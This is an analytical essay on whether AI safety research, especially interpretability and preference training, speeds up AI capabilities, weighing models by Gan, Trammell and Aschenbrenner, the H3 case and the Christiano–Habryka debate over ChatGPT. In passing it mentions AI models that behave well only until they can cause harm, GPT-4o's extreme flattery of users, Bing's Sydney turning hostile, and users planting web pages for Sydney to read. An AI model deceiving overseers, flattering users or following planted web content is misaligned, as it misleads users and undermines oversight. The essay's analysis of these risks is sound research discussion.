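The 2 percent figure depends on judgment at every stage, and nobody has measured how much hazard safety research removes. The 75 percent probability comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which also judged that government limits on each company's risk would cut it to about 40 percent. Gan treats these limits as equivalent to a one-year pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research must be for the pause to have that effect. If the forecasters had expected the limits to cut the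 probability only to 60 percent, the same calculation would give about 0.037 units a month, and a lost week would raise later hazard by 0.8 percent.

The calibration also assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive at every level of AI capability. But Christiano thinks most safety work so far has been worth less than a tenth as much as work done when dangerous AI is close. If so, losing a week of safety research in 2023 did far less harm than the table suggests.

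Gan examines a milder version of this idea by asking when a one-year pause for safety research would do the most good. With constant productivity, the best time is the very start, because early knowledge protects against everything that follows. This remains true if productivity triples over the period. If half the early knowledge also goes out of date by the end, the best start moves to month 9.2. So within the scenario, the view that later time is more valuable depends heavily on whether lessons from weaker models carry over to stronger ones. (Christiano has in mind a larger rise in productivity over a longer time, which these cases don't rule out.)

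Slowing down can raise the risk of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing. Gan considers one rule that limits capability research to 7.7 percent of compute, which lengthens the 18 months to 30. If safety research is useless, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer with each dangerous model.

A one-year pause at the start has the opposite effect. Even if safety research is useless, the pause lowers the probability by 4.7 points, because the lab waits while its model is fairly safe and then uses its extra compute to pass through the dangerous levels faster. This is surprising, because a rush after a pause is what people fear from an overhang. The result depends on step risk rising only in proportion to speed. Gan warns that if it rises more steeply, the rush could add danger, and Christiano's preference for gradual progress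 would have more support.

### When standing still is dangerous

Slowing down also looks worse if the world is already in danger. *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by the economist Philip Trammell and the AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, studies this possibility for technology in general. It defines catastrophe as extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare, and begins with a model that contains only state risk.

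If the annual danger depends only on the level of technology, total risk is the danger at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels. Moving faster cuts the time at every level, so it lowers the total, even if the next few levels are more dangerous than the present one. Stopping forever at a level with any danger makes catastrophe certain eventually. In one illustration, where the danger today is 0.1 percent a year and the chance of long-run survival is 65 percent, jumping ahead by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

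The result holds only if the danger eventually falls towards zero fast enough for survival to be possible. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain at any steady speed. The result also requires everything that affects the danger, safeguards as well as hazards, to advance together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which technology becomes steadily more dangerous while safeguards improve on a fixed timetable. If technology grows with the square root of time, the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If it grows somewhat faster than in proportion to time, the chance falls to zero because the safeguards improve too slowly.

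They give an economic reason to expect safeguards to keep up. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a sensible government gives up more consumption for safety. Danger may then rise for a while and fall later, as pollution has in some countries. Faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner. But the authors assume that governments choose the best policy by their own standards, and they acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the result. The researchers who feared that regulation would lag behind AI were describing this kind of failure.

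Speed makes no difference to total step risk if running two risky experiments at once is exactly as dangerous as running them in sequence, and policy doesn't change. Gan makes the same assumption. If running them together is more dangerous, speed adds risk, and if it is less dangerous, speed reduces it. A good policy response can make speed safer because one safeguard may cover several experiments. For example, monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against accidents at many laboratories, though each laboratory still needs its own safety equipment.

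In a 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. That rate could still be well below the current one, so their conclusion doesn't establish the stronger claim in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on that version, that "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." The commentary itself quotes a passage in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that faster growth increases transition risk if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

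Delaying a superintelligent AI with the right goals could also leave people exposed for longer to dangers from other technologies. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) names synthetic biology, nanotechnology and autonomous weapons, and argues that such an AI would probably help humanity survive them. It recommends delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a strategy that Bostrom calls differential technological development.

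When a safety measure speeds up AI, the speed-up is usually less even than in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model. The measure may bring forward powerful models and one way of controlling them, while legislatures, inspectors and most other safety research continue at their old pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample is closer to that situation, and so is Gan's equation early in the scenario, when losing a week does more harm than the state risk it avoids. A measure that also brings the other safeguards forward is much more likely to make up for the lost time.

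## Does safety research make AI more capable?

If speeding up AI by even a week means losing some safety research, it matters how much safety research itself speeds up AI. Safety and capability researchers study the same models with much the same tools, so it is hard to avoid making AI somewhat more capable while doing safety research. People disagree about how large this effect is and how much useful safety work is worth giving up to prevent it.

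### How spillover happens

Some methods make models both safer and more capable. Preference training is the most disputed example. Methods meant to improve capability can also improve safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that pretraining, which developers use to make models more accurate, also makes them more robust and easier to monitor.

Safety research can also make AI more capable by explaining how existing models work. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network, partly in the hope of catching a model that deceives people. An engineer who reads their explanation of how a model recalls facts may see how to build one that recalls them better. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a post by two safety researchers, adds that a tool that reliably showed whether a network had learned a concept would let engineers adjust its training much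 faster.

If more capable models score better on a safety test, a team aiming for a higher score can get it by making its model more capable, and then report the gain as progress on safety.

Finally, safety research can make products reliable enough to use. Christiano notes that companies hesitate to release a system that confidently states falsehoods, so research on honesty has commercial value even if it doesn't improve the model's abilities. Some advocates of a strict line between safety and capability research accept this but think the effect is much smaller than the effect of working on capabilities directly. They add that the same argument would count against public warnings about AI catastrophe, which also draw attention and investment to AI.

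### Induction heads and H3

The clearest documented case began with interpretability research. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, which are circuits in a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what followed it. If a story mentions "Doctor Okafor", an induction head helps the model write "Okafor" the next time it reaches "Doctor". The researchers argued that this copying accounts for most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

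That December, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used the idea to design H3, a new component for language models, in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. Most language models are Transformers, which rely on attention. Attention compares each token (a word or part of a word) with the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A state space model reads the text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the work grows only slightly faster than the length. But state space models were worse at language, and the team used two small tests to find out why.

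In the induction head test, a model reads 30 symbols, one of which is a special marker. The marker appears again at the end, and the model has to name the symbol that followed it the first time. In the associative recall test, the model reads a list of letters paired with numbers, then sees one of the letters again and has to give its number. The team tried small models with two layers:

| Model | Induction head test | Associative recall test |
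|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5% | 25% |
| S4D (earlier state space model) | 35.6% | 86% |
| Gated State Spaces (earlier state space model) | 6.8% | 78% |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100% | 100% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the earlier models could not remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens in different parts of a text. H3 can do both. One part holds the most recent tokens, another can hold a token for the rest of the text, and multiplying signals acts as a gate between them. If the letter "a" comes just before a 3, the gate opens and H3 stores the 3. When "a" appears again, a second gate releases the 3.

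The design also helped with real text. The team measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. Among models with about 125 million parameters, perplexity was 24.0 for the better of the two earlier state space models, 21.0 for H3, 20.6 for a Transformer and 19.6 for a hybrid of H3 with two attention layers. The team then built hybrids of up to 2.7 billion parameters, which had lower perplexity than Transformers of the same size and could generate text 2.4 times as fast.

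Interpretability deserves only part of the credit. In the same comparison, a hybrid of two attention layers and the older Gated State Spaces scored 19.8, almost as good as the H3 hybrid. The new component therefore made a large difference alone but a small one when attention layers could handle the recall. The speed came from a property that state space models already had and from a new algorithm that made better use of the chips. Fu and colleagues also credit the associative recall test to separate work. Anthropic's study probably helped them find the weakness sooner, but they might well have found it anyway.

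H3 belongs to a line of research that led to Mamba, a better-known state space model. Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues report in *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) that Transformers still dominate language tasks, although some developers combine them with Mamba. Jamba, for example, has seven Mamba layers for every attention layer. One version needs 9 gigabytes of memory to keep track of about 256,000 tokens, compared with 80 gigabytes for a Transformer of a similar class. Attention still does better at exact retrieval and associative recall, the weakness H3 was meant to fix. The leading companies disclose little about how they build their models, so outsiders can't rule out that some have borrowed from this work.

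### What the H3 case shows

For some safety researchers, the worry that safety research could make AI more capable was only theoretical until H3. Critics of interpretability argue that any discovery about neural networks can be used to improve either capabilities or alignment, and that capabilities will usually benefit more because they are easier to improve and more people work on them.

One reply is that safety research can still reduce risk overall even if it makes models more capable. Another way to increase capability adds little when many easy ones already exist, but a workable alignment method could be very valuable if there are hardly any others.

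Skeptics also say that none of the new designs that earlier papers credited to interpretability made it into the best models. In their view, researchers' clever structures usually perform worse than simple ones trained with more compute. But they acknowledge that a single exception could have a very large effect, so past failures are weak evidence that the next discovery will be harmless.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives a longer list of successes. In 2013, two researchers found a better image classifier by using a new method of explaining a network's decisions. Research on induction heads led to the models H3 and BASED. The discovery of register tokens, which give a model extra working space, improved vision models. Potts also includes research on how Transformers represent word order, which helped make very long inputs possible.

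Few of these examples show safety research speeding up AI. Potts was defending interpretability against the charge that it is useless, and counted almost any careful analysis of how networks behave as interpretability. Much of that work had nothing to do with safety.

For supporters of interpretability as a safety measure, it is more worrying that in August 2025 Potts could not name a case in which it had clearly made AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users to an extreme degree, people noticed from its behavior, and as far as the public knows, OpenAI fixed the problem without tracing it to any circuit. He recommends that the field "diversify away from AI safety" and seek more improvements to models. If researchers follow this advice, interpretability could contribute more to AI capabilities without becoming more useful for safety.

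### Rewarding each step of reasoning

OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a study of process supervision, may be another case. In process supervision, people mark each step of a model's solution to a mathematical problem, and a reward model learns to predict their marks. In outcome supervision, the reward model learns only from whether the final answer is right. Process supervision appeals to safety researchers because a model rewarded only for its answers might reach them by reasoning that nobody would approve of.

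Process supervision, a method with a safety rationale, also made an AI system better at mathematics than outcome supervision did. When the researchers used each reward model to pick the best of many attempted solutions, the system solved about 78 percent of a sample of competition problems with process supervision and about 72 percent with outcome supervision.

There is less evidence that later reasoning models depended on rewarding individual reasoning steps. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. It also tried rewarding individual steps but reported that this was unsuccessful, partly because it is hard to define a step or judge whether it is right. OpenAI has not published enough about how it trained its own reasoning models to show whether they depended on this method.

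Process supervision is often presented as part of scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems whose work people can't fully judge. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) make the broader complaint that researchers increasingly use the term "scalable oversight" for improving performance in mathematics, without addressing any particular safety problem.

### Measuring safety against capability

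To avoid such confusion, Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that safety research should improve safety relative to general capabilities. Researchers should measure how much a method advances a safety goal, then check whether it also improves general capabilities, such as an image classifier's accuracy. More cautious researchers should look for methods that leave general capabilities almost unchanged.

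This rule can change what people work on. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy (having correct beliefs), calibration (having the right amount of confidence in them) and honesty (reporting them faithfully). Greater accuracy makes a model more capable, so they recommend working on calibration and honesty. Anomaly detection (noticing unusual inputs) is another promising area. More accurate image models tend to be better at it, but some methods improve it without making the model much more accurate.

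Ren, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues tested whether common safety benchmarks make this distinction. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, using a statistical method called principal component analysis to combine its results on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The score captured about 71 percent of the variation between models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and −100 percent means they are reversed.

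| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers like those people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Calibration error | Has confidence that matches its accuracy | 20.1% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists attempts to trick it into causing harm | −31.4% |
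| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety tests mostly tracked capability. For comparison, math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, have a correlation of 81.5 percent. GPQA was meant to support experiments in overseeing superhuman AI, but in this analysis it worked much like any other capability test.

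How researchers measure a goal can matter as much as the goal. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5 percent with accuracy because it adds two things together:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement

Refinement here is the average of P × (1 − P), where P is the chance that the model is right at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model is right 60 percent of the time and always reports 60 percent confidence. Its calibration error is zero and its refinement is 0.6 × 0.4, so its Brier score is 0.24. Another model is right 95 percent of the time but always reports 100 percent confidence. Its calibration error is 0.05², or 0.0025, and its refinement is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475, so its Brier score is 0.05. Lower scores are better, so the overconfident model does much better on a test meant to measure calibration.

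These correlations show that more capable models do better on many safety tests, but not that trying to improve their scores makes them more capable. A team that works on a property that would have improved anyway has mostly wasted its time, though a misleading score could also lead a company to release a dangerous model.

A simple remedy is to apply a safety method to one model and compare the results before and after. Ren and colleagues agree that this can help but doubt that researchers will keep doing it. In one area of robustness research, researchers introduced measures that controlled for capability, but later work moved away from them.

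The study covers models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 3, and its correlations may no longer hold. Ren and colleagues expected the correlations to change and recommended repeating the analysis as training methods develop. For example, scores on one set of trick questions may have measured something other than general ability in older models and only later come to correlate with general ability.

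### Should safety methods make models better?

Christiano objects to making the avoidance of spillover a goal in itself. He imagines one project that produces 10 units of safety progress and 1 unit of capability progress, and another that produces 1 unit of safety and no capability. If a unit of capability does X times as much harm as a unit of safety does good, the projects are worth:

first project = 10 − X

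second project = 1

The first project is better if X is less than 9. A rule against any spillover, or one favoring the highest ratio of safety to capability, would always lead to choosing the second.

Supporters of the stricter rule reply that researchers may apply this test badly, even if it is the right way to judge a project. Researchers have strong incentives to make models more capable, they compete with one another, and they can easily persuade themselves that X is small. A simple rule against spillover may lead to better decisions than a calculation they can skew. This is a reasonable argument for outside scrutiny, but it doesn't show that X is large.

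The two sides are closer on projects that deliberately build stronger models to study their dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that safety researchers can work on neglected problems while others advance capabilities. Christiano finds this argument more persuasive than the case for a general ban on spillover, because the research can often wait until stronger models exist, whereas a general ban would put whole areas off limits indefinitely.

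Some people want safety methods to make models better. The *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* argue that criminals will choose whichever model is easiest to misuse, so it isn't enough for a few careful developers to use safeguards. The speaker wants techniques that every developer would adopt for their own benefit even without widespread international regulation, as they did with preference training. On this view, a technique with no commercial value could make a model very safe and still do little good, because the least careful developers wouldn't use it.

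### How large is the effect?

Christiano thinks safety research speeds up AI progress only a little, because safety researchers are few and most aren't trying to speed it up. He estimates that if a tenth of researchers worked on safety and ignored whether their work made AI more capable, they would make overall progress less than 1 percent faster. Even adding 10 percent more capability researchers might speed it up by only about 3 percent, because researchers duplicate one another's work and progress depends heavily on compute.

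Christiano also uses a simple model to estimate that the harm from spillover is between 1 and 10 percent of the benefit of safety research, and after some corrections he settles on about 1 percent. Avoiding spillover could sacrifice much more of that benefit. He thinks that if researchers gave up 30 percent of possible safety topics, they would lose more than 30 percent of their progress, because they would crowd into the topics that remained. They would have to drop work on robustness and preference training, and he warns that this would mean abandoning realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays.

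Christiano's 1 percent figure covers all alignment researchers together, so it already includes the small contributions that *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* warns would quickly add up if every researcher reasoned this way. A better objection is that averages are misleading if a few discoveries matter far more than the rest. One of his critics argues that safety researchers produce an unusually large share of the most valuable ideas, including Christiano's own early work on human feedback. Christiano replies that when people concerned about safety have sped AI up, they have mostly done it on purpose, above all by training GPT-3. Both sides are making informed guesses, and nobody has measured how much safety research has sped AI up in total.

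An equation from Gan gives a sense of how much difference spillover could make. It describes how fast capability rises:

pace = φ(F) × √(x × K)

K is a lab's total compute, x is the share it spends on capability research, and φ(F) is how productive research is with a model of capability F. In the usual 18-month scenario, x is 50 percent and K doubles every six months. Suppose that a fraction of the compute spent on safety also advances capability, and does so as well as capability research would. If any extra safety compute comes from serving customers, the equation gives these times to the end of the scenario:

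| Fraction of safety compute that also advances capability | 5% of compute on safety | 25% of compute on safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 months | 18.0 months |
| A tenth | 17.9 months | 17.7 months |
| Half | 17.7 months | 16.8 months |
| All | 17.5 months | 15.8 months |

When the usual 5 percent of compute goes to safety, even complete spillover shortens the 18 months by only about 16 days. The research then produces around 3 percent less safety knowledge than it would have over the full 18 months, so it is still well worth doing if it works as Gan assumes. When a quarter of all compute goes to safety, complete spillover shortens the period by more than two months.

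This calculation counts safety research as, at most, another form of capability research. It leaves out the spillover that people fear most from interpretability, in which a discovery leads to a much better architecture that could make all later research more productive.

Gan also considers a regulator that must fix the share of compute for safety before anyone knows how well safety research works. The regulator chooses the rule that would fall least short of the best rule in hindsight. If safety research has no effect on capabilities, committing early makes the outcome only slightly worse in the cases Gan tests. Spillover makes early commitment more of a problem because it changes how quickly better models reach customers, and therefore how much customers lose under a given rule. A regulator that limits this loss would need to know about the spillover to tell which rules stay within that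 limit.

A rule requiring labs to spend a quarter of their compute on safety would also be hard to enforce. Inspectors may be able to see how much compute a lab uses, but telling safety research from capability research is harder, because genuine safety research can also make AI more capable. Labs would have a reason to choose the safety projects most likely to improve their products.

### Deciding what to publish

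Researchers can limit spillover by controlling who sees their results. But publication lets more people build on the work and find mistakes in it, and it attracts newcomers to the field. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* therefore recommends publishing most work widely, but sharing results with a high potential to advance capabilities only with a small group of trusted people at first. A basic insight into how networks learn deserves more caution than another example of a known circuit. A wider audience includes a larger share of readers who care more about capabilities than alignment, and nobody can reliably withdraw a result once it is online.

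Anthropic made a similar distinction in 2023, when it said that it generally didn't publish research aimed at making models more capable but did publish much of its safety research. Sorting research by its aim misses cases like the research on induction heads, which was meant to help people understand models but also helped others design a new one. Sorting by likely use would catch more of these cases, but it would require researchers to predict how others will use their findings.

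The post collects opinions from researchers who disagree about how much this matters. One would publish almost all interpretability work and thinks there are much bigger problems to worry about. Another thinks the understanding needed for alignment would probably also allow massive capability gains, and wants organizations to have confidentiality agreements with each other before anyone reaches that point. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, worries that secrecy would hold back a field that still has a lot to learn. He and Stephen Casper, another of the researchers, would rather people chose different projects to begin with, since work too risky to publish is often not worth doing.

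According to the post, better interpretability tools will probably be more useful for both safety and capabilities. The small effect that interpretability has had on capabilities so far is therefore not very reassuring, since it may only mean that the tools weren't yet good enough to help much with either.

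## Did training on human preferences make language models commercially viable?

Critics say that preference training sped up AI mainly by making models easier to use, and therefore easier to sell. Most of the argument is about how well ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, would have done without preference training.

### How preference training works

After pretraining, a language model simply continues whatever text a user types. It may respond to a question with more questions, because questions often come in lists on the web. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that tries to do what the user asks. The training had three steps:

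1. People wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, and it used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model wrote several answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and people ranked them. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict which answers people would prefer.
3. The language model answered another 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

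Nobody has to read the answers in the third step, which makes the method affordable. The method also lets people teach a model to do things they can recognize but couldn't do themselves.

The reward model turns choices into scores with a formula that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, took from earlier research on rankings:

probability that people prefer A to B = exp(score of A) ÷ [exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)]

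If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that people will choose A 73 percent of the time. With a two-point lead, the prediction rises to 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in a similar way.

### From video games to ChatGPT

The 2017 experiments used Atari games and simulated robots. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip that showed better behavior. About an hour of these comparisons taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to reward with a formula. People judged less than 1 percent of what the AI system did during training.

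Christiano and colleagues gave safety as one of their motives. A robot scored by a simple formula for a clean table may get a high score without cleaning the table the way its owner wants. They thought communicating people's real goals to AI systems would be a significant step towards solving this problem.

Christiano later explained that he had wanted to make further safety research possible. He thinks the simplest plausible way to align AI is to have people judge its actions and train it on their judgments. He expected problems once AI systems did things people couldn't evaluate, or behaved well only until they could cause harm. Possible remedies included having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. But before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had little interest in remedies for its deeper problems.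 He hoped a working version would change their minds.

Safety researchers did much of the commercial development of training on human preferences. A first attempt with language models in 2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, started a larger team in 2018, and it completed its first language project in 2019. Christiano then took over the team, which improved the method in a follow-up project on summarizing text until it seemed ready for products. Some members began to apply it to OpenAI's products, which led to InstructGPT.

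People who compared answers from InstructGPT and GPT-3 preferred InstructGPT's 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 percent as much compute as training GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' uses, investing in alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. These results are good evidence for the critics' claim that preference training had commercial value.

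The safety results were mixed. InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time on tasks based on a given text, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but was more toxic when asked to be toxic. It usually followed instructions even if doing so could cause harm.

OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT with the same methods, adding conversations in which people played both the user and the assistant. OpenAI started from a newer model in the GPT-3.5 series and offered the chatbot for free. According to an account that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

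### Christiano and Habryka on ChatGPT

When Christiano defended his work on preference training in 2023, he wrote that the method didn't yet matter much to AI companies' revenue and that imitation worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that he found this confusing so soon after ChatGPT's success. In his view, preference training was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and most of ChatGPT's success was due to it. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation.

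Christiano credited other changes. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with ordinary users, made it easy to try, and built it on a stronger model than GPT-3. People also hadn't noticed how much language models had improved, so they were surprised when they finally used one. Christiano thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He argued that someone would have closed the gap between what models could do and what people believed they could do, probably when GPT-4 came out (in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT). He accepted that one could reasonably call the release of ChatGPT a very destructive decision, though that criticism applies to the release rather than the training method.

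Habryka doubted that supervised training would have been enough. He considered controversial remarks the biggest problem with earlier chatbots, and thought it would have been much harder to teach a model to avoid them by writing example dialogues. Christiano thought the biggest problem with those chatbots was that their underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5.

They disagreed less about the $10 billion once Habryka explained which total he was comparing it with. He put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including what large companies spent internally. Christiano had been thinking of a narrower total, and said he would probably agree that ChatGPT had raised the broader one by 2 to 5 percent. Another commenter thought Habryka's figures were inflated and guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion between them, which would make an extra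 $10 billion a 20 percent increase.

### What the comparisons show

The closest public comparison is between two OpenAI models from 2022. OpenAI used supervised training for text-davinci-002 and added reinforcement learning from human preferences for text-davinci-003. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, tested both on 21 sets of language tasks. The newer model did about as well as the older one on most tasks, but worse at judging the sentiment of a text and deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. When asked what reviewers thought of particular laptop features, without examples to follow, the older model got about 86 percent right and the newer one about 84 percent. Ye and colleagues concluded that preference training makes a model's answers more like a person's but does not directly improve its performance.

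This supports Christiano's view that preference training did little for the capabilities most relevant to risk. It is weaker evidence about sales, because customers mostly wanted help with other tasks. Classification and question answering made up about 18 percent of the requests that Ouyang and colleagues sampled from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. On requests like these, people preferred InstructGPT to a model with only supervised training about 73 percent of the time. A company choosing a chatbot would probably care more about that result than about a two-point difference on a test of laptop reviews.

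The older model also learned from human ratings, because its training included answers from earlier models that people had scored 7 out of 7. The comparison therefore shows what reinforcement learning added to a model that had already benefited from human judgments, but it can't show how a chatbot would have done without any.

John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, takes a position between Christiano's and Habryka's. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that one round of training on human-written answers probably wouldn't have been enough to match ChatGPT. Several rounds, with people editing the model's own answers each time, could have come "pretty close", but would have taken considerable work. OpenAI's launch announcement gives one reason imitation alone can fall short. The best answer depends on what the model knows, but human-written examples reflect what their writers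 know, so a model that imitates them may learn to confidently state things it doesn't know.

Habryka found more support in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which launched in February 2023 and sometimes became hostile towards users. Relying on another commenter's guess about how it was trained, he took it to be an example of the best a company could do without preference training, and judged it unfit to sell. He predicted that Microsoft would have to use preference training to fix it. But others on the forum blamed Microsoft's poor use of supervised training, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that better models without reinforcement learning did not. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted pages for it to find.

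Schulman's account gives another reason to doubt that Sydney misbehaved because it lacked preference training. He says OpenAI's first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 were unreliable and sometimes produced "pretty unhinged outputs", even though OpenAI had trained them with all the methods behind its instruction-following models, including reinforcement learning. However, a participant in the forum discussion pointed out that ordinary tests reveal little about how a model copes with people who are trying to make it misbehave, and Habryka replied that this was basically his point. Companies worry about those cases, and preference training may help most there.

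One commenter cited Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional or famous characters, as evidence that people would enjoy a chatbot without preference training. The company seemed to rely on prompts and supervised training on role-play. But the commenter added that its underlying models might have had preference training too, which makes the example inconclusive. Christiano also noted that language-model applications were making hundreds of millions of dollars. Some may have used OpenAI's instruction-following models, though, so their revenue doesn't show what plain GPT-3 could have earned.

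The timing of ChatGPT's success suggests that preference training was not enough on its own. OpenAI had already released InstructGPT, and text-davinci-003 came out a few days before ChatGPT, but neither caused a comparable sensation. Schulman thinks putting a chat interface on an earlier model trained with reinforcement learning would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT. He told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that about 30 or 40 friends and relatives of the staff tried the chatbot before its release and liked it, but nobody raved about it. He thinks it caught on because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality, and perhaps because it made things up slightly less.

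The chat format also improved the training. Schulman says that people found it confusing to judge whether a model had completed a text helpfully, but knew intuitively how a helpful robot should behave in conversation. Their judgments produced a model that had a more consistent personality and was better at recognizing its own limits. Christiano and Habryka disagree about whether to credit the interface or the training, but part of ChatGPT's quality came from combining them.

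Preference training was commercially valuable but not indispensable. ChatGPT probably needed a lot of human judgment in its training, but its developers could have supplied that judgment without reinforcement learning. Schulman's alternative, repeated editing, would have been slower and possibly worse.

### Would others soon have used it?

The idea of training AI systems on human preferences is older than OpenAI's work. Christiano and colleagues cite many studies, going back to at least 2011, in which AI systems learned from human ratings or rankings. They say their main contribution was making the method work with modern neural networks on much harder tasks. By 2020, other researchers had used human feedback as a reward for AI systems that held conversations, translated text or wrote stories.

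Christiano therefore thinks somebody was certain to apply the method to language models, and that companies would have done so once it mattered commercially. For example, Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and turned to language models after the success of GPT-3, so Christiano expects he would have developed this method or something equally good.

Schulman's account suggests that the safety researchers made a difference. He told Manke that the first version resembling today's method appeared in the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, which he attributed to OpenAI's safety team. Although he might have found the method without them, he saw the potential of this research after the team had used it to summarize text, and then decided to join in.

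Habryka wanted evidence from companies with no connection to the original researchers. At the time, he knew of only one other company with its own system for preference training, Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind wouldn't have been fully independent either, since three of the 2017 paper's authors worked there and Irving later joined it. Habryka could ask why unconnected companies hadn't adopted the method in the two years after GPT-3 if it was so obviously useful.

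Companies can also overlook valuable ideas for years. TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a summary of a later interview, quotes Schulman as saying that with full hindsight, a few people could have built something at the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. Doing so would have been much harder without hindsight, but his claim is a reason to doubt that competition brings every useful method to market quickly.

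Once GPT-3 had shown what large models could do, companies had a strong reason to make them follow instructions, so someone would probably have adopted preference training or a close substitute within a few years. Safety researchers probably sped up its adoption, but the evidence doesn't show whether by months or by years.

The benefits are just as uncertain, since Christiano and his colleagues can claim credit only for the safety research that their head start made possible. Christiano thinks the best argument against the value of his work is that most of the research meant to build on it didn't work well with GPT-3 and began to work only with later models. He had expected techniques such as debate to produce interesting results with models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need. Safety researchers could have worked on other things in the meantime.

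### How much time did it cost?

Christiano made a "wild guess" that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The guess covers both preference training and his part in training early language models, but it leaves out his colleagues' work, so it isn't an estimate of the effect of preference training as a whole.

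He also estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. The estimate covers everything that made the product popular, including the interface and free access. He thought a 2 to 5 percent increase in AI investment would account for one or two weeks, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year.

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT brought powerful AI 8 to 16 weeks closer. He guessed that the money it attracted would speed up powerful AI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go to companies trying to build such systems. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race. Since he attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to preference training, his figures imply that the method accounted for at least 4 to 8 weeks.

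Simple arithmetic gives results between the two. If AI investment grows by 50 percent a year, a lasting increase of 2 to 5 percent puts it about two and a half to six weeks ahead of where it would otherwise have been. AI progress would move ahead by less than that if it also depended on things money can't quickly buy, and by more if the new money was unusually well targeted.

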